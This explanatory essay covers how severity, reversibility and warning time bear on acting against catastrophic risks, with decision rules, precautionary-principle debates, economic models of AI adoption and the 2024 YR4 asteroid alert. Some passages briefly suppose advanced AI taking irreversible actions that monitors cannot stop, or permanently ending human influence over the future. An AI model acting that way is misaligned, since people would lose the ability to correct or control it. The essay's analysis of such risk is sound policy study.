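# Severity, reversibility and warning time in deciding how much to act on a catastrophic risk

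## Three questions about a possible catastrophe, and the date by which one must act

A catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that would do serious harm on a very large scale. Koessler and Schuett (2023) loosely set that scale at several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global political and social order in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a review of methods that AI developers could borrow from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. Pandemics, asteroid impacts and nuclear war are familiar examples, and many researchers now add advanced AI. Governments and companies must decide how much to spend to prevent such events, usually without having seen one, and often while specialists still disagree about how likely the event is.

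The likelihood of a catastrophe gets most of the attention, but deciding how much to act also requires knowing how bad it would be, whether people could undo it, and whether warning signs would appear early enough to be useful.

Severity is how much harm an event would do, in deaths, money or lost future. Reversibility is how far, how fast and at what cost people could undo the harm after it has begun. Warning time is the time between the first usable warning sign and the point of no return. A warning sign is an observation, made before the harm occurs, that would lead a competent assessor to consider the harm more probable. The point of no return is the moment after which no available action can prevent the harm. A long wait before the harm becomes visible therefore does not necessarily mean a long warning time.

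The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. For example, when a hard disk fails with the only copy of a family's photographs on it, the severity is low, since nobody gets hurt and a new disk is cheap, but the loss is close to irreversible. The disk may click for a week before it fails or stop without a sound, but the amount of warning does not change what the photographs were worth or the chance of recovering them once they are lost.

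Severity and reversibility are separate questions even at the largest scale. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction from a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which could in principle happen while people stay alive and even prosperous. Such a loss might cause no deaths and would still be irreversible. A financial collapse or a regional war can be extremely severe and leave the survivors able to rebuild. In practice, severity and irreversibility do correlate, because a harm that destroys enough also destroys the means of repair.

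### Undoing harm, and losing the chance to learn

Reversibility comes in degrees. In *Prometheus unbound*, a study of how to classify risks, Klinke and Renn (1999) call damage irreversible if the situation that existed before it cannot be restored, and they give reforestation and water cleaning as examples of possible restoration. Even in these cases, restoration is only partial. A replanted forest takes many decades to mature and does not bring back a species that died out with the old one. Similarly, a population can regain its numbers after an epidemic, but the people who died are still lost. So it helps to ask how much would be restored, by when, and who would pay.

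Some systems make this harder because they have a tipping point, a threshold beyond which the system moves to a different state by itself. Removing the original cause is then not enough to restore the earlier state.

The least reversible harms rule out recovery altogether. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 2002 essay that brought the term "existential risk" into wide use, argued that trial and error cannot work against them because an error leaves nobody able to learn from it. Toby Ord, another philosopher, develops the point in *The Precipice* (2020), where he defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

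Most safety practice depends on trial and error. After an air crash, investigators study the wreckage and regulators change the rules, which makes later flights safer. This method works only when accidents are small enough to survive and common enough to study. If a harm is unrecoverable, the first full-scale case can't be used to prevent a second, so protection has to come from theory, near misses and smaller events that partly resemble the large one. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety, because no one would be left to observe a record that included the catastrophe.

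This argument applies only to unrecoverable harms, and people sometimes call a harm unrecoverable too quickly. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that showing how AI could cause severe disruption establishes much less than showing that it could cause extinction or some other permanent loss. Human populations are dispersed and live in very different circumstances, and some can adapt after a disaster that ruins others. An assessor who calls a harm irreversible therefore needs to explain why intervention, survival and rebuilding would all fail.

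### Counting back from the point of no return

Suppose a harm reaches its point of no return in year 20, and the response time, from the decision to act until the action takes effect, is 8 years. The latest start date is the point of no return minus the response time, or year 12.

In this example, the first usable warning sign comes in year 6 and conclusive proof comes in year 15. Warning time is 14 years, but the window for intervention, the period from the first usable warning sign to the latest start date, runs only from year 6 to year 12. No one has proof during that window. A government that waits for proof starts in year 15, three years too late, and its response takes effect in year 23.

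The mistake is easy to make because the harm may not show until year 30 or 40. In year 15 nothing visible has happened, the evidence has only just become firm, and there seem to be decades left.

The outcome depends on the response time as much as on the science. Proof arrives 5 years before the point of no return, so waiting for it would be safe if the response took 5 years or less. Cutting the response from 8 years to 5 helps exactly as much as getting the proof in year 12 instead of year 15. It may also be easier, because people can schedule the stockpiling of equipment or the passage of enabling laws, but not a discovery. A response that took 15 years would have to start by year 5, a year before the first sign. When the response time exceeds the warning time, protection is possible only if it begins before the first sign.

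Nobody facing a real risk knows these dates exactly. If the point of no return could fall anywhere between year 16 and year 24, the latest start date falls anywhere between year 8 and year 16. Someone who plans for the early end may act some years sooner than necessary, and may be responding to a false alarm, a warning that leads to action against a harm that would not have occurred. Someone who plans for the late end may respond too late to prevent anything. Which error is worse depends on the severity and reversibility of the harm, so one cannot decide when to act from the dates alone.

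It also matters who decides that the evidence is sufficient. The first Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), in 2023, framed one of its questions around the severity, probability, time sensitivity and recoverability of harms from AI, and acknowledged that opinions differ on all four. Participants argued for setting clear warning signs and thresholds in advance, and for settling who should monitor them. The timing example gives a reason to do this early, because officials who begin to argue in year 6 about what would count as a warning will use up the time left to act.

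### How probable does the harm have to be?

Knowing the latest start date does not tell a decision-maker whether to act by then. For that one needs some way of weighing an uncertain harm against a certain cost. A simple rule is to act when

p × a × D > C

where p is the probability that the harm occurs if nobody acts, a is the share of the harm that action can still avert, D is the damage, and C is the cost of acting in the same units as D. Without action the expected loss is p × D. Action removes the share a of that loss and costs C whether or not the harm was ever coming. Rearranged, the rule gives the lowest probability at which acting pays: p must exceed C / (a × D).

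Suppose D is $1,000 billion and C is $20 billion. The probability needed then depends on how much of the harm can still be averted.

| Share of the harm still avertable (a) | Probability needed before acting pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 40% |
| 0.02 | 100% |

In this rule, severity sets D. Reversibility can reduce D, because when people can repair most of the damage afterwards, the loss shrinks to the cost of repair plus whatever they went without in the meantime. Warning time affects a, which stays high while there is still time for a full response before the point of no return and falls as that time runs out.

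Delay can raise the probability needed to justify acting faster than new evidence raises the estimated probability. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and acting costs 20. At first the estimated probability is 3% and all of the harm is avertable, so the expected benefit of acting is 30 and acting is justified. Some years later, better evidence has raised the probability to 8%, but only a fifth of the harm is still avertable. The expected benefit is now 16, and acting is no longer justified because the probability would have to be at least 10%. A committee that followed only the probability would think the case for acting had grown stronger. If the cost has also risen, as it often does when people act in a hurry, the probability needed is higher still. At a cost of 40, it would be 20%.

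Where 2% is the break-even point, a government that acts on fifty independent risks of that size spends 1,000 to avert, on average, one loss of 1,000. The other forty-nine actions are false alarms and will look like waste afterwards, even though each was reasonable on the evidence at the time. A public that judges decisions by their outcomes will come to distrust the people who made them, even if those people followed the rule correctly.

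The rule is rough. Nobody has frequency data for events that have never happened, and in this example the decision depends on whether the probability is 1% or 3%, a difference that few forecasters could defend. The rule also assumes that the decision-maker must act now or never. If they can postpone, the value of keeping the choice open until more is known (option value) may favour waiting even when the inequality holds. Some also argue that when the damage is total ruin, it should not be multiplied by a small probability at all.

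Most organisations use a simpler tool, the risk matrix, which is a grid that assigns each risk a priority based on its likelihood and consequence. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend risk matrices to AI developers because they allow comparison across very different risks. They also mention a variant that replaces likelihood with the vulnerability of the system at stake. Neither version accounts for time. The harm from the timing example, as it stands in year 11, would get the same priority as an equally likely and equally damaging harm that engineers could prevent within a month. Yet the decision about the first harm cannot wait more than another year, while the decision about the second probably can. This is more a limit on the matrix's purpose than a defect, and Koessler and Schuett advise against relying on any single technique. An organisation that ranks its risks this way still needs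 to record the date by which it must act on each one.

### Precaution, and what it can forbid

Lawyers and diplomats faced a similar problem in environmental policy, where opponents of a measure could often object, nearly always correctly, that the science was unsettled. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective" steps to protect the environment. This is the best-known statement of the precautionary principle.

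Principle 15 is more modest than its reputation. It rules out only one reason for delay, the lack of full scientific certainty. It applies if the threatened damage is either serious or irreversible. The word "cost-effective" keeps C in the calculation, and under an earlier sentence of the principle, states are to apply the precautionary approach "according to their capabilities". In the timing example, a government that followed Principle 15 could not justify waiting until year 15 merely because proof was missing. But the principle would not help it choose between year 6 and year 12, or judge how much evidence is enough.

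In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) places the Rio text among the weak forms of precaution, which he calls sensible. He says regulators may be right, for example, to limit low-level exposure to a carcinogen before anyone has established an incontrovertible link with disease. He objects to a stronger form, which he sums up as "better safe than sorry" (Sunstein 2003). It requires people to be cautious until someone has shown that a thing is safe, and not to demand unambiguous evidence that it is dangerous.

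But precautions carry risks too. A regulator who holds back a new medicine until trials have excluded every danger protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. If any possible harm is a reason to refuse, the regulator can neither approve the medicine nor withhold it, because either choice might kill patients. Applied consistently, the strong principle therefore forbids both acting and not acting. Sunstein argues that people who think the principle favors one course of action have usually noticed the risks on only one side.

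Defenders can break the tie by placing the burden of proof on whoever introduces the new thing. This gives an answer, but it ignores the harms of the existing situation, which are serious for the patient who goes without the medicine.

Sunstein later tried to keep what was sound in the precautionary principle by limiting it to the harms it suits best. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes two narrower principles. When a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. When catastrophic outcomes are possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case. A companion article, *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), gives three grounds for the second principle. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay without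 justification when the costs of precaution are immediate and the benefits lie far in the future. And risk, where assessors can attach probabilities to the outcomes, differs from uncertainty, where they cannot.

The narrowing helps because most everyday precautions do not involve catastrophe on either side, so the principle no longer applies to everything. It does not remove the objection entirely, because where both acting and failing to act could do irreversible harm, a regulator still has to compare the two, as in the medicine example. Paying now for the option to act later also makes sense only if the later decision comes before the latest start date. In the timing example, a government might spend years 6 to 12 on preparations that cut the response time from 8 years to 4. The latest start date would then move to year 16, and the proof in year 15 would arrive in time. Spending the same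 money on more research, without shortening the response, might only produce a better description of the harm.

### When change is easy and when it is hard

With new technologies, there is another reason why good evidence tends to come too late for effective action. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply, but they know too little about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time the effects are plain, factories, jobs, habits and laws have developed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that a Royal Commission in the early days of the motor car thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

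In the rule, p is hardest to estimate when a is highest and C is lowest. The dilemma is a tendency with exceptions in both directions. Some harms can be foreseen from basic chemistry before a product goes on sale. Some technologies can still be changed late. Governments removed lead from petrol decades after it came into general use, though this could not undo the exposure of children who had grown up beside busy roads.

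Collingridge thought that trying to forecast better was largely hopeless, and instead recommended choosing technologies that remain correctable, meaning that their users can discover a mistake early and fix it quickly and at low cost. In the terms of the timing example, he wanted to keep response times short. His advice is attractive when people can choose between designs, but less useful when a technology is dangerous because it spreads or persists on its own.

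Klinke and Renn tried to build these considerations into the assessment itself. Besides probability and extent of damage, they score how uncertain the estimates are, how widely the damage spreads, how long it persists and how irreversible it is. They also score the delay between the initial event and its impact, and the risk's potential to mobilise people who feel that someone has violated their interests or values. These eight criteria combine into a huge number of risk types, so Klinke and Renn reduce them to six classes with names from Greek antiquity.

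The sword of Damocles stands for damage that is very large and very improbable, such as a major meteorite impact. Cyclops, who had one eye, stands for risks where assessors can estimate the possible damage but not its probability. Pythia, the oracle whose answers were obscure, covers risks where both are uncertain. Pandora's box covers damage that is widespread, persistent and irreversible, such as that from long-lived pollutants. Medusa stands for risks that frighten people more than the evidence warrants.

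The remaining class, named after Cassandra, the prophetess whose warnings nobody believed, covers harms that are probable and severe but arrive so long after their cause that few people feel any urgency. Gradual climate change is the standard example. Such a risk would already rank highest in a matrix of likelihood against consequence, and the delay score explains why it may still attract little action. To turn that score into the latest date to start acting, an assessor would still need to know when the harm becomes unavoidable and how long the response would take.

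## When waiting to learn is better than acting, and when it is not

The rule p × a × D > C leaves out the option of delaying the decision while looking for better evidence. Delay can be cautious, as when a regulator holds back a new drug, or risky, as when a government puts off building a sea wall. In either case, it is useful only if someone might learn something in the meantime that would change the decision, and if a wrong decision today would be hard to undo.

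### The value of one period's delay

In an invented example, a regulator can allow a new technology now or one period later. Allowing it now gains b = 10 over waiting. With probability p = 0.1 the technology is dangerous and causes a loss of L = 200. Otherwise it yields 30.

If the regulator waits, there is a probability q that tests reveal whether the technology is dangerous. If the regulator releases a technology that turns out to be dangerous, there is a probability w that a usable warning sign appears and withdrawal takes effect before the point of no return, in which case the release does no harm. The release is fully reversible when w = 1 and irreversible when w = 0.

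Releasing now brings the 10 for certain, plus 30 with probability 0.9, which is worth 27 on average. Against that stands the loss of 200, which happens only if the technology is dangerous and no warning comes in time:

Release now = 10 + 27 − 0.1 × (1 − w) × 200 = 37 − 20 × (1 − w)

If the regulator waits and the tests succeed, a safe technology goes ahead and a dangerous one does not, which is worth 27 on average. If the tests reveal nothing, the regulator releases the technology anyway, one period late and no better informed, for an expected 27 − 20 × (1 − w). The second case has probability 1 − q, so:

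Wait = 27 − (1 − q) × 20 × (1 − w)

Subtracting the first value from the second leaves q × 20 × (1 − w) − 10. Since the 20 is p × L and the 10 is b, waiting is better when

q × p × (1 − w) × L > b

The left side is the harm that waiting prevents. Waiting prevents harm only if the technology is dangerous, the tests detect the danger, and no warning after release would come in time. With these numbers, p × L is 20, so waiting is better when q × (1 − w) exceeds 0.5.

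| Chance that waiting reveals the truth (q) | Chance of harmless withdrawal (w) | Value of waiting | Value of releasing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 27 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 27 | 27 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 23.8 | 21 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 25 | 27 |
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 17 |

The yield of 30 does not appear in the inequality because waiting postpones that gain without giving it up. So even a very useful technology can be worth delaying if little is lost by the delay itself. A good system for detecting trouble and withdrawing the product weakens the case for waiting, even if the technology is just as likely to be dangerous.

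The same test applies at the end of each period. Suppose nothing can be withdrawn, and the first round of tests has a q of 0.8 but the second has a q of only 0.3 because the remaining questions are harder. The first delay is worthwhile because it prevents 16 of expected harm, more than the 10 lost by waiting. The second delay also loses 10 but prevents only 6, so it is not worthwhile.

The result assumes that the tests never flag a safe technology as dangerous. If they sometimes did, waiting would lose part of the 27. With q = 1 and w = 0, its advantage would disappear once the tests wrongly flagged more than about 37% of safe technologies. The result also assumes no discounting, so a gain that arrives a period later counts in full.

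The third assumption is that releasing the technology is still worthwhile if waiting has taught the regulator nothing. That holds here, because even at w = 0 a release after a fruitless wait has an expected value of 7. If L were 400, that value would be −13, and the regulator would shelve the technology unless tests had shown it to be safe. Releasing it immediately would be worth −3, so waiting would be better even if the chance of learning anything were tiny.

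Now suppose the regulator can learn about the risk only by releasing the technology, so that q = 0. The left side of the inequality is then zero for any value of w, and delay loses 10. The choice is between releasing the technology and never releasing it. With L = 400 and no possibility of withdrawal, the regulator should refuse permanently. If there were a 50% chance of withdrawing it without harm, releasing now would be worth 17. So when tests cannot show beforehand whether the technology is safe, work on detection and withdrawal can make an unacceptable release acceptable, but a pause without such work gains nothing.

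### Option value, and money that cannot be recovered

Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, illustrates option value with an investment such as a dam. It costs 500 to build and earns 200 in the first period. In the second period it earns either 1,000 or nothing, with equal probability, and gains in that period are discounted at 10%. Building now has an expected value of about 155, so an ordinary cost–benefit analysis would approve it. But if the investor waits until the second-period return is known, and builds only if it is 1,000, the expected value is about 227.

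The difference of about 73 is the value of not committing yet. If the investor could get the 500 back, there would be no reason to wait, because building now and abandoning the dam later would be at least as good. Waiting would also have no advantage if no new information were coming. The same two conditions apply in the regulator's example, where waiting gains nothing if w = 1 or q = 0.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced the idea to environmental economics in 1974. They considered decisions such as whether to develop a natural area, where development can be postponed but not undone. They showed that people should be less willing to take the irreversible step when they expect to learn more. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) point out in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* that this holds even for a society that is neutral about risk and only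 adds up expected gains and losses.

But protection can be irreversible too. Charles Kolstad and Robert Pindyck, writing about climate policy and pollution, pointed out that money spent on equipment to control emissions cannot be recovered if the damage later proves slight. The equipment may have no other use and may take decades to wear out. This kind of irreversibility gives waiting an option value, which is a reason to delay spending on protection.

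Acting early can waste money that can't be recovered, and waiting can allow damage that can't be undone. Suppose a treatment plant costs 100 and removes a pollutant that has a 50% chance of being harmless. Research will settle the question in a year, and if the pollutant is harmful the plant will be worth building. Building now has an expected loss of 50, because there is a 50% chance that the 100 is wasted. If the pollutant is harmful and another year of exposure would do 20 of permanent damage, the expected loss from waiting is 10 and the government should wait. If that year would do 150 of damage, the expected loss is 75 and the government should build now.

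Even when a harm is irreversible, deciding when to act requires comparing the damage that would become permanent during a delay with the money that would be irrecoverably spent by acting now. Early action is often better when the first steps are cheap or useful for other purposes, because little is lost if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

### Does expecting better science justify more caution now?

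In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein derived a general condition for when the prospect of learning should change today's decision. Suppose someone decides how much of something to consume now, receives new evidence, and then decides again. Let J(c, ρ) be the best expected result they can achieve if they consume c now and later hold the beliefs ρ. Then ∂J/∂c is the effect of a little more consumption today on that result. The prospect of better evidence should reduce consumption now if ∂J/∂c is a concave function of ρ, and increase it if ∂J/∂c is convex.

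The reason is that better evidence will move people's beliefs further from where they are today, up or down, though on average they stay the same. This wider spread lowers the expected reward for consuming today if that reward is a concave function of beliefs, and raises it if the function is convex.

The condition is exact but hard to apply. De Lara (2018) explains in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* that it depends on the difference between two convex functions, and that this difference may be neither convex nor concave. It is also hard to see what the condition requires of people's actual preferences.

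Gollier and colleagues found a more usable version for a substance that may be toxic. People consume c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and the damage in the second period is x × (δ × c₁ + c₂), where x is the unknown toxicity and δ is the fraction of the first period's consumption that remains toxic. Research between the periods narrows down x. The question is whether people should consume less in the first period if they expect this research than if they expect none.

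Two effects work against each other. Because people will be able to adjust to what they learn, they can expect to be better off later, and so they have less reason to hold back today. But their later exposure will also depend on which news arrives, which makes their future position more variable. People who save more when the future is uncertain will then want to hold back more. Gollier and colleagues show that the second effect can prevail only if

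P ≥ 2A

where A = −v″/v′ measures aversion to risk and P = −v‴/v″ measures prudence, the strength of the motive to save against an uncertain future. The function v is the satisfaction people get from consumption, and the primes mark its first, second and third derivatives. In words, prudence must be at least twice as large as risk aversion.

For a common family of preferences, whether P exceeds 2A depends only on relative risk aversion, γ. If v(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), then A = γ/x and P = (γ + 1)/x, so P exceeds 2A when γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. At γ = 1, a 1% rise in consumption adds as much to a rich person's satisfaction as to a poor person's. It adds more to the rich person's when γ is below 1 and less when γ is above 1.

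It is very uncertain whether real people meet the condition. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and say that explaining why shares have returned so much more than safe bonds would require a value around 30. If γ is above 1, the prospect of better science is a reason to consume more of the suspect substance now, at least if people can fully adjust later.

Irreversibility can change how learning affects early consumption. Gollier and colleagues add the restriction that people cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays naturally. In a numerical example with γ = 0.5, moving from no information to the best information they consider reduces early consumption from 10 to 4 without the restriction, and from 10 to less than 2 with it. At γ = 1, learning has no effect until the restriction starts to bind, after which it makes people more cautious. At γ = 2, the restriction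 works against the effect that learning has without it, and somewhat better information can either raise or lower early consumption.

In many climate models of the 1990s, the expectation of learning more later made little difference to how much emissions should fall at first, and economists used this result to support modest early cuts. Gollier and colleagues suggest that the result may come from setting γ = 1 and leaving out irreversibility, rather than from anything about the climate.

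The condition P ≥ 2A guarantees more caution when the risk is small, when there are only two possible levels of damage, or when preferences belong to a wider family that includes the one above. Otherwise, whether it leads to more caution depends on the particular risk. In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that the general advice to keep more flexibility under greater uncertainty has a "weak economic basis".

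That conclusion concerns only whether expecting to learn should make people more careful than they would otherwise be. A substance can still be dangerous enough to restrict today, even if the prospect of research adds nothing to the case for restricting it. The problem also doesn't arise in the regulator's example, because the regulator adds up gains and losses without any aversion to risk.

### When the loss is total

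Some critics reject this kind of calculation for the worst harms. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue for separating ordinary harm from ruin, a loss from which the whole system cannot recover. A gambler can keep playing after losing part of his money but not after losing all of it, however good the next bet would have been.

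Taleb and colleagues first argue that small risks of ruin add up when they are repeated. Someone who accepts a one-in-10,000 risk once for a good reason will usually find a good reason to accept another. After 10,000 such risks, the chance of having survived them all is about 37%, and after 50,000 it is under 1%. They conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

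Their second argument is that ruin counts as an infinite loss, because they measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, and ruin lasts forever. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They conclude that cost–benefit analysis no longer applies and that the people who propose the action must show that it is safe. Like Bostrom, they add that evidence of ruin would arrive too late to use.

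Taleb and colleagues apply their precautionary principle only to harm that is irreversible and spreads through a connected system. They would leave a small number of nuclear power plants to ordinary cost–benefit analysis, because even a very bad accident would stay local. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which they say can spread uncontrollably and interbreed with wild plants. The principle would not forbid crossing the road, despite complaints that it would, because a pedestrian's death, though irreversible, does not spread to everyone else.

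The repetition argument shows that one should judge a policy of accepting small risks as a whole, not each risk alone. But ruin becomes certain only if the risks continue and don't shrink fast enough. If a society faced a 1% risk this year and halved it every year after, its total risk over all time would stay below 2%.

The argument from infinity is weaker because it depends entirely on whether a probability is exactly zero or merely very small, which nobody can measure for a new technology. Taleb and colleagues sensibly allow that some risks are practically zero, because the earth has survived trillions of natural variations. But someone still has to judge which new risks belong in that group, and the dispute over genetically modified crops is about whether their risks do.

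Inaction can also lead to ruin. A society that gives up a technology may lose its protection against an epidemic, a famine or an asteroid. If ruin is possible either way, both expected losses are infinite and the argument cannot be used to decide which is worse. This is the most extreme form of Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle.

Taleb and colleagues reject the claim that the world needs modified crops to prevent famine. They compare it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and argue that hunger comes mainly from bad economic and agricultural policy. They also warn that new interventions against a threat can create new systemic risks, so it is usually better to remove the cause of the threat. This is good advice for dangers that people create, but it does not help with a natural pandemic or a meteorite, both of which they list among the events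 whose effects can spread across the world. In those cases, their argument that small risks add up when repeated applies to doing nothing, because each unprotected year is another exposure.

The regulator's example can include this. Let r be the probability that, during the period of waiting, a different catastrophe of the same size L happens that the technology would have prevented. Waiting is then better when

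(q × p × (1 − w) − r) × L > b

With q = 1, w = 0 and the original numbers, waiting is better only if r is below 5%. When L is very large, the ordinary gain b hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether releasing the technology or holding it back is more likely to end in ruin. A very severe harm is therefore a good reason to ignore small commercial benefits, but not the dangers of delay.

### Economic models of artificial intelligence

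Economists who study advanced AI mostly treat its worst outcome as a very large but finite loss. In 2023, Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, built a model in which AI raises economic growth but has a small probability of causing human extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) write in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that whether it is best to use AI in Jones's model depends crucially on relative risk aversion and on whether there is a limit to the satisfaction consumption can bring.

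The formula for v above shows why. If γ is above 1, satisfaction approaches a ceiling as consumption rises, so even unlimited growth adds only a limited amount to the value of being alive. People who are already comfortable would then accept very little risk of extinction for it. If γ is 1 or less, satisfaction has no ceiling, and enough growth could justify a considerable risk. High risk aversion is therefore a reason not to use AI in Jones's model, while in Gollier and colleagues' model it weakens the effect of expected learning on caution. The two results are compatible because Jones asks how much danger is worth accepting when there is no learning about the risk.

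In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from the sums people accept in return for taking small risks with their own lives. If avoiding a death is worth $10 million, then removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head in the United States. This argument holds even if future generations are given no value. But the $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. If the available research could remove only a tenth of it, that research would be worth at most $10,000 per person, and if no one knows how to reduce the risk, a large budget would achieve little.

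Acemoglu and Lensman study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology such as AI when people can learn about its dangers over time. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, in which case some sectors that have already switched will be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which might not be able to remove language models even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

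In their model, harm is proportional to the technology's capability, and people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. As long as no disaster occurs, people become more confident that none will. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a disaster is coming, and that such a disaster would take ten years on average to arrive. After ten years without one, they would put the chance at about 4%.

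A sector should switch when the immediate gain in output exceeds

μ × λ × η × loss

where μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the probability that the sector could not switch back. The loss includes both the lasting damage and the old output given up. The comparison resembles the one in the regulator's example, with η in the place of 1 − w.

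In this model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting in sectors where misuse would do little damage and moving to the rest as confidence grows. Under fairly weak conditions, adoption is slow at first and speeds up only when people are almost sure there will be no disaster. Private firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too fast, and may start in the wrong sectors. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for a social media company while harming democracy. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If those are impractical, a government can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

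More surprisingly, when damages are large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. One reason is that its potential damage grows with its capability. The other is that when benefits grow almost as fast as people discount the future, most of their value lies far ahead, so a short delay loses little, while permanent damage loses a great deal. In the early years, faster improvement can instead justify faster adoption, because it also widens the new technology's lead over the old one. This is a reason not to treat rapid progress as an argument for rapid adoption, but the result depends on damage rising with capability and on growth staying below the discount rate.

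The case for waiting also assumes that we can learn whether a technology is harmful without using it. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) drops that assumption and gets a different answer. His model has two periods, and a regulator chooses how widely people use AI in each. Each unit of use brings a known benefit, and may also bring damage larger than the benefit. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out after the first period equals the share of full adoption that the regulator allowed, so with no adoption the regulator learns nothing.

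If people can reverse adoption, the regulator should allow either full adoption or none, and full adoption can be right even when the expected damage in the first period exceeds the benefit. Suppose each unit of use brings a benefit of 10 and a possible damage of 40, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Learning raises the probability of harm below which adoption is worthwhile from 25% to about 39%, because the regulator can stop after one bad period but keep the benefits if no harm occurs. These figures follow from the payoffs Gans sets out, not from the general threshold printed in his 2024 draft, which has a sign error and would give a higher limit.

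With the same numbers but irreversible adoption, full adoption is best only when the probability of harm is below about 15%. At 25%, the best choice is to adopt halfway, which still gives the regulator an even chance of discovering any harm and limits how much of it becomes permanent. Irreversibility therefore restores a reason for caution, but it supports a limited trial rather than a complete stop. Gans draws the same lesson for policy in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a Project Syndicate commentary that recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development.

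Developers can find some dangers of AI before release, for example by testing whether a model helps people write malicious software. Other effects, such as those on employment or on how children learn, may appear only when millions of people use a system. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) considers beta testing, which can provide evidence without full adoption. A regulator could therefore reasonably delay a release to test for the first kind of danger, then allow a limited trial to look for the second.

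A limited trial is safe only if its effects stay limited. In Gans's model, damage is proportional to use, so halving adoption halves the harm. That is plausible for a tool that a few hospitals or schools try out, but not for something that copies itself or spreads on its own, since one release could do as much damage as a thousand.

Monitoring cannot always make up for this. In the model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), no amount of detection can replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. This follows largely from the assumption that reviewers cannot intercept the irreversible action, which is the case w = 0 in the regulator's example. Anyone who proposes to learn from a trial therefore has to show that people could stop it after the first warning sign, and how long that would take.

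## Asteroid 2024 YR4: years of warning and a launch deadline

Studying an asteroid doesn't make an impact more likely, so waiting to learn more does little harm at first. But an asteroid a few dozen metres across is bright enough to track for only a few months around a close pass, and the next pass may be years away. Astronomers had almost eight years' notice of a possible impact by asteroid 2024 YR4, but they expected to learn nothing new for most of that time.

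A telescope in Chile, part of the ATLAS survey, found 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed the Earth. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) report in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4 during a Torino scale level 3 alert* that the centres that monitor impact risks soon identified a roughly 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision on 22 December 2032. The chance passed 1% on 27 January 2025, and two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of organisations that detect and track asteroids, issued its first official impact notification.

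By then only larger telescopes could usefully measure the asteroid's position, and the full moon stopped observations from 9 to 15 February. NASA's estimate reached 3.1% on 18 February. As some of the world's largest telescopes followed the asteroid, the estimate fell to 0.27% on 20 February and 0.004% on 23 February.

An impact would have released about 7.7 megatons of energy, some 500 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb, and could have caused damage up to 50 km away. The possible impact sites ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and central Africa to India and Bangladesh. The asteroid might have destroyed a large city or exploded over open ocean. The harm would have been local, and with enough notice governments could have evacuated the area.

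### Why the probability rose before it fell

The percentage reflected astronomers' uncertainty about the orbit. Small errors in the measured position grow over eight years into a long strip of places where the asteroid might be on the impact date. If every place in the strip is equally likely, the probability of impact is the Earth's width divided by the strip's length, so a strip 100 Earth-widths long gives 1%. New observations shorten the strip, which raises the probability as long as the Earth is still inside it. At 32 Earth-widths the probability is about 3%. Once the strip no longer includes the Earth, the probability drops to almost nothing.

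NASA's orbit calculations followed this pattern. The distances in the table are for the time of the possible impact in 2032.

| Date of estimate (2025) | Best estimate of distance from Earth | Uncertainty either way | Probability of impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January | 2,552,000 km | 9,620,000 km | 0.14% |
| 27 January | 7,000 km | 1,605,000 km | 1.2% |
| 18 February | 123,000 km | 458,000 km | 3.1% |
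| 20 February | 241,000 km | 291,000 km | 0.27% |
| 23 February | 268,000 km | 207,000 km | 0.004% |

Between 27 January and 18 February, the best estimate of the asteroid's path moved away from the Earth, but the impact probability more than doubled because the strip of possible paths was shrinking so fast.

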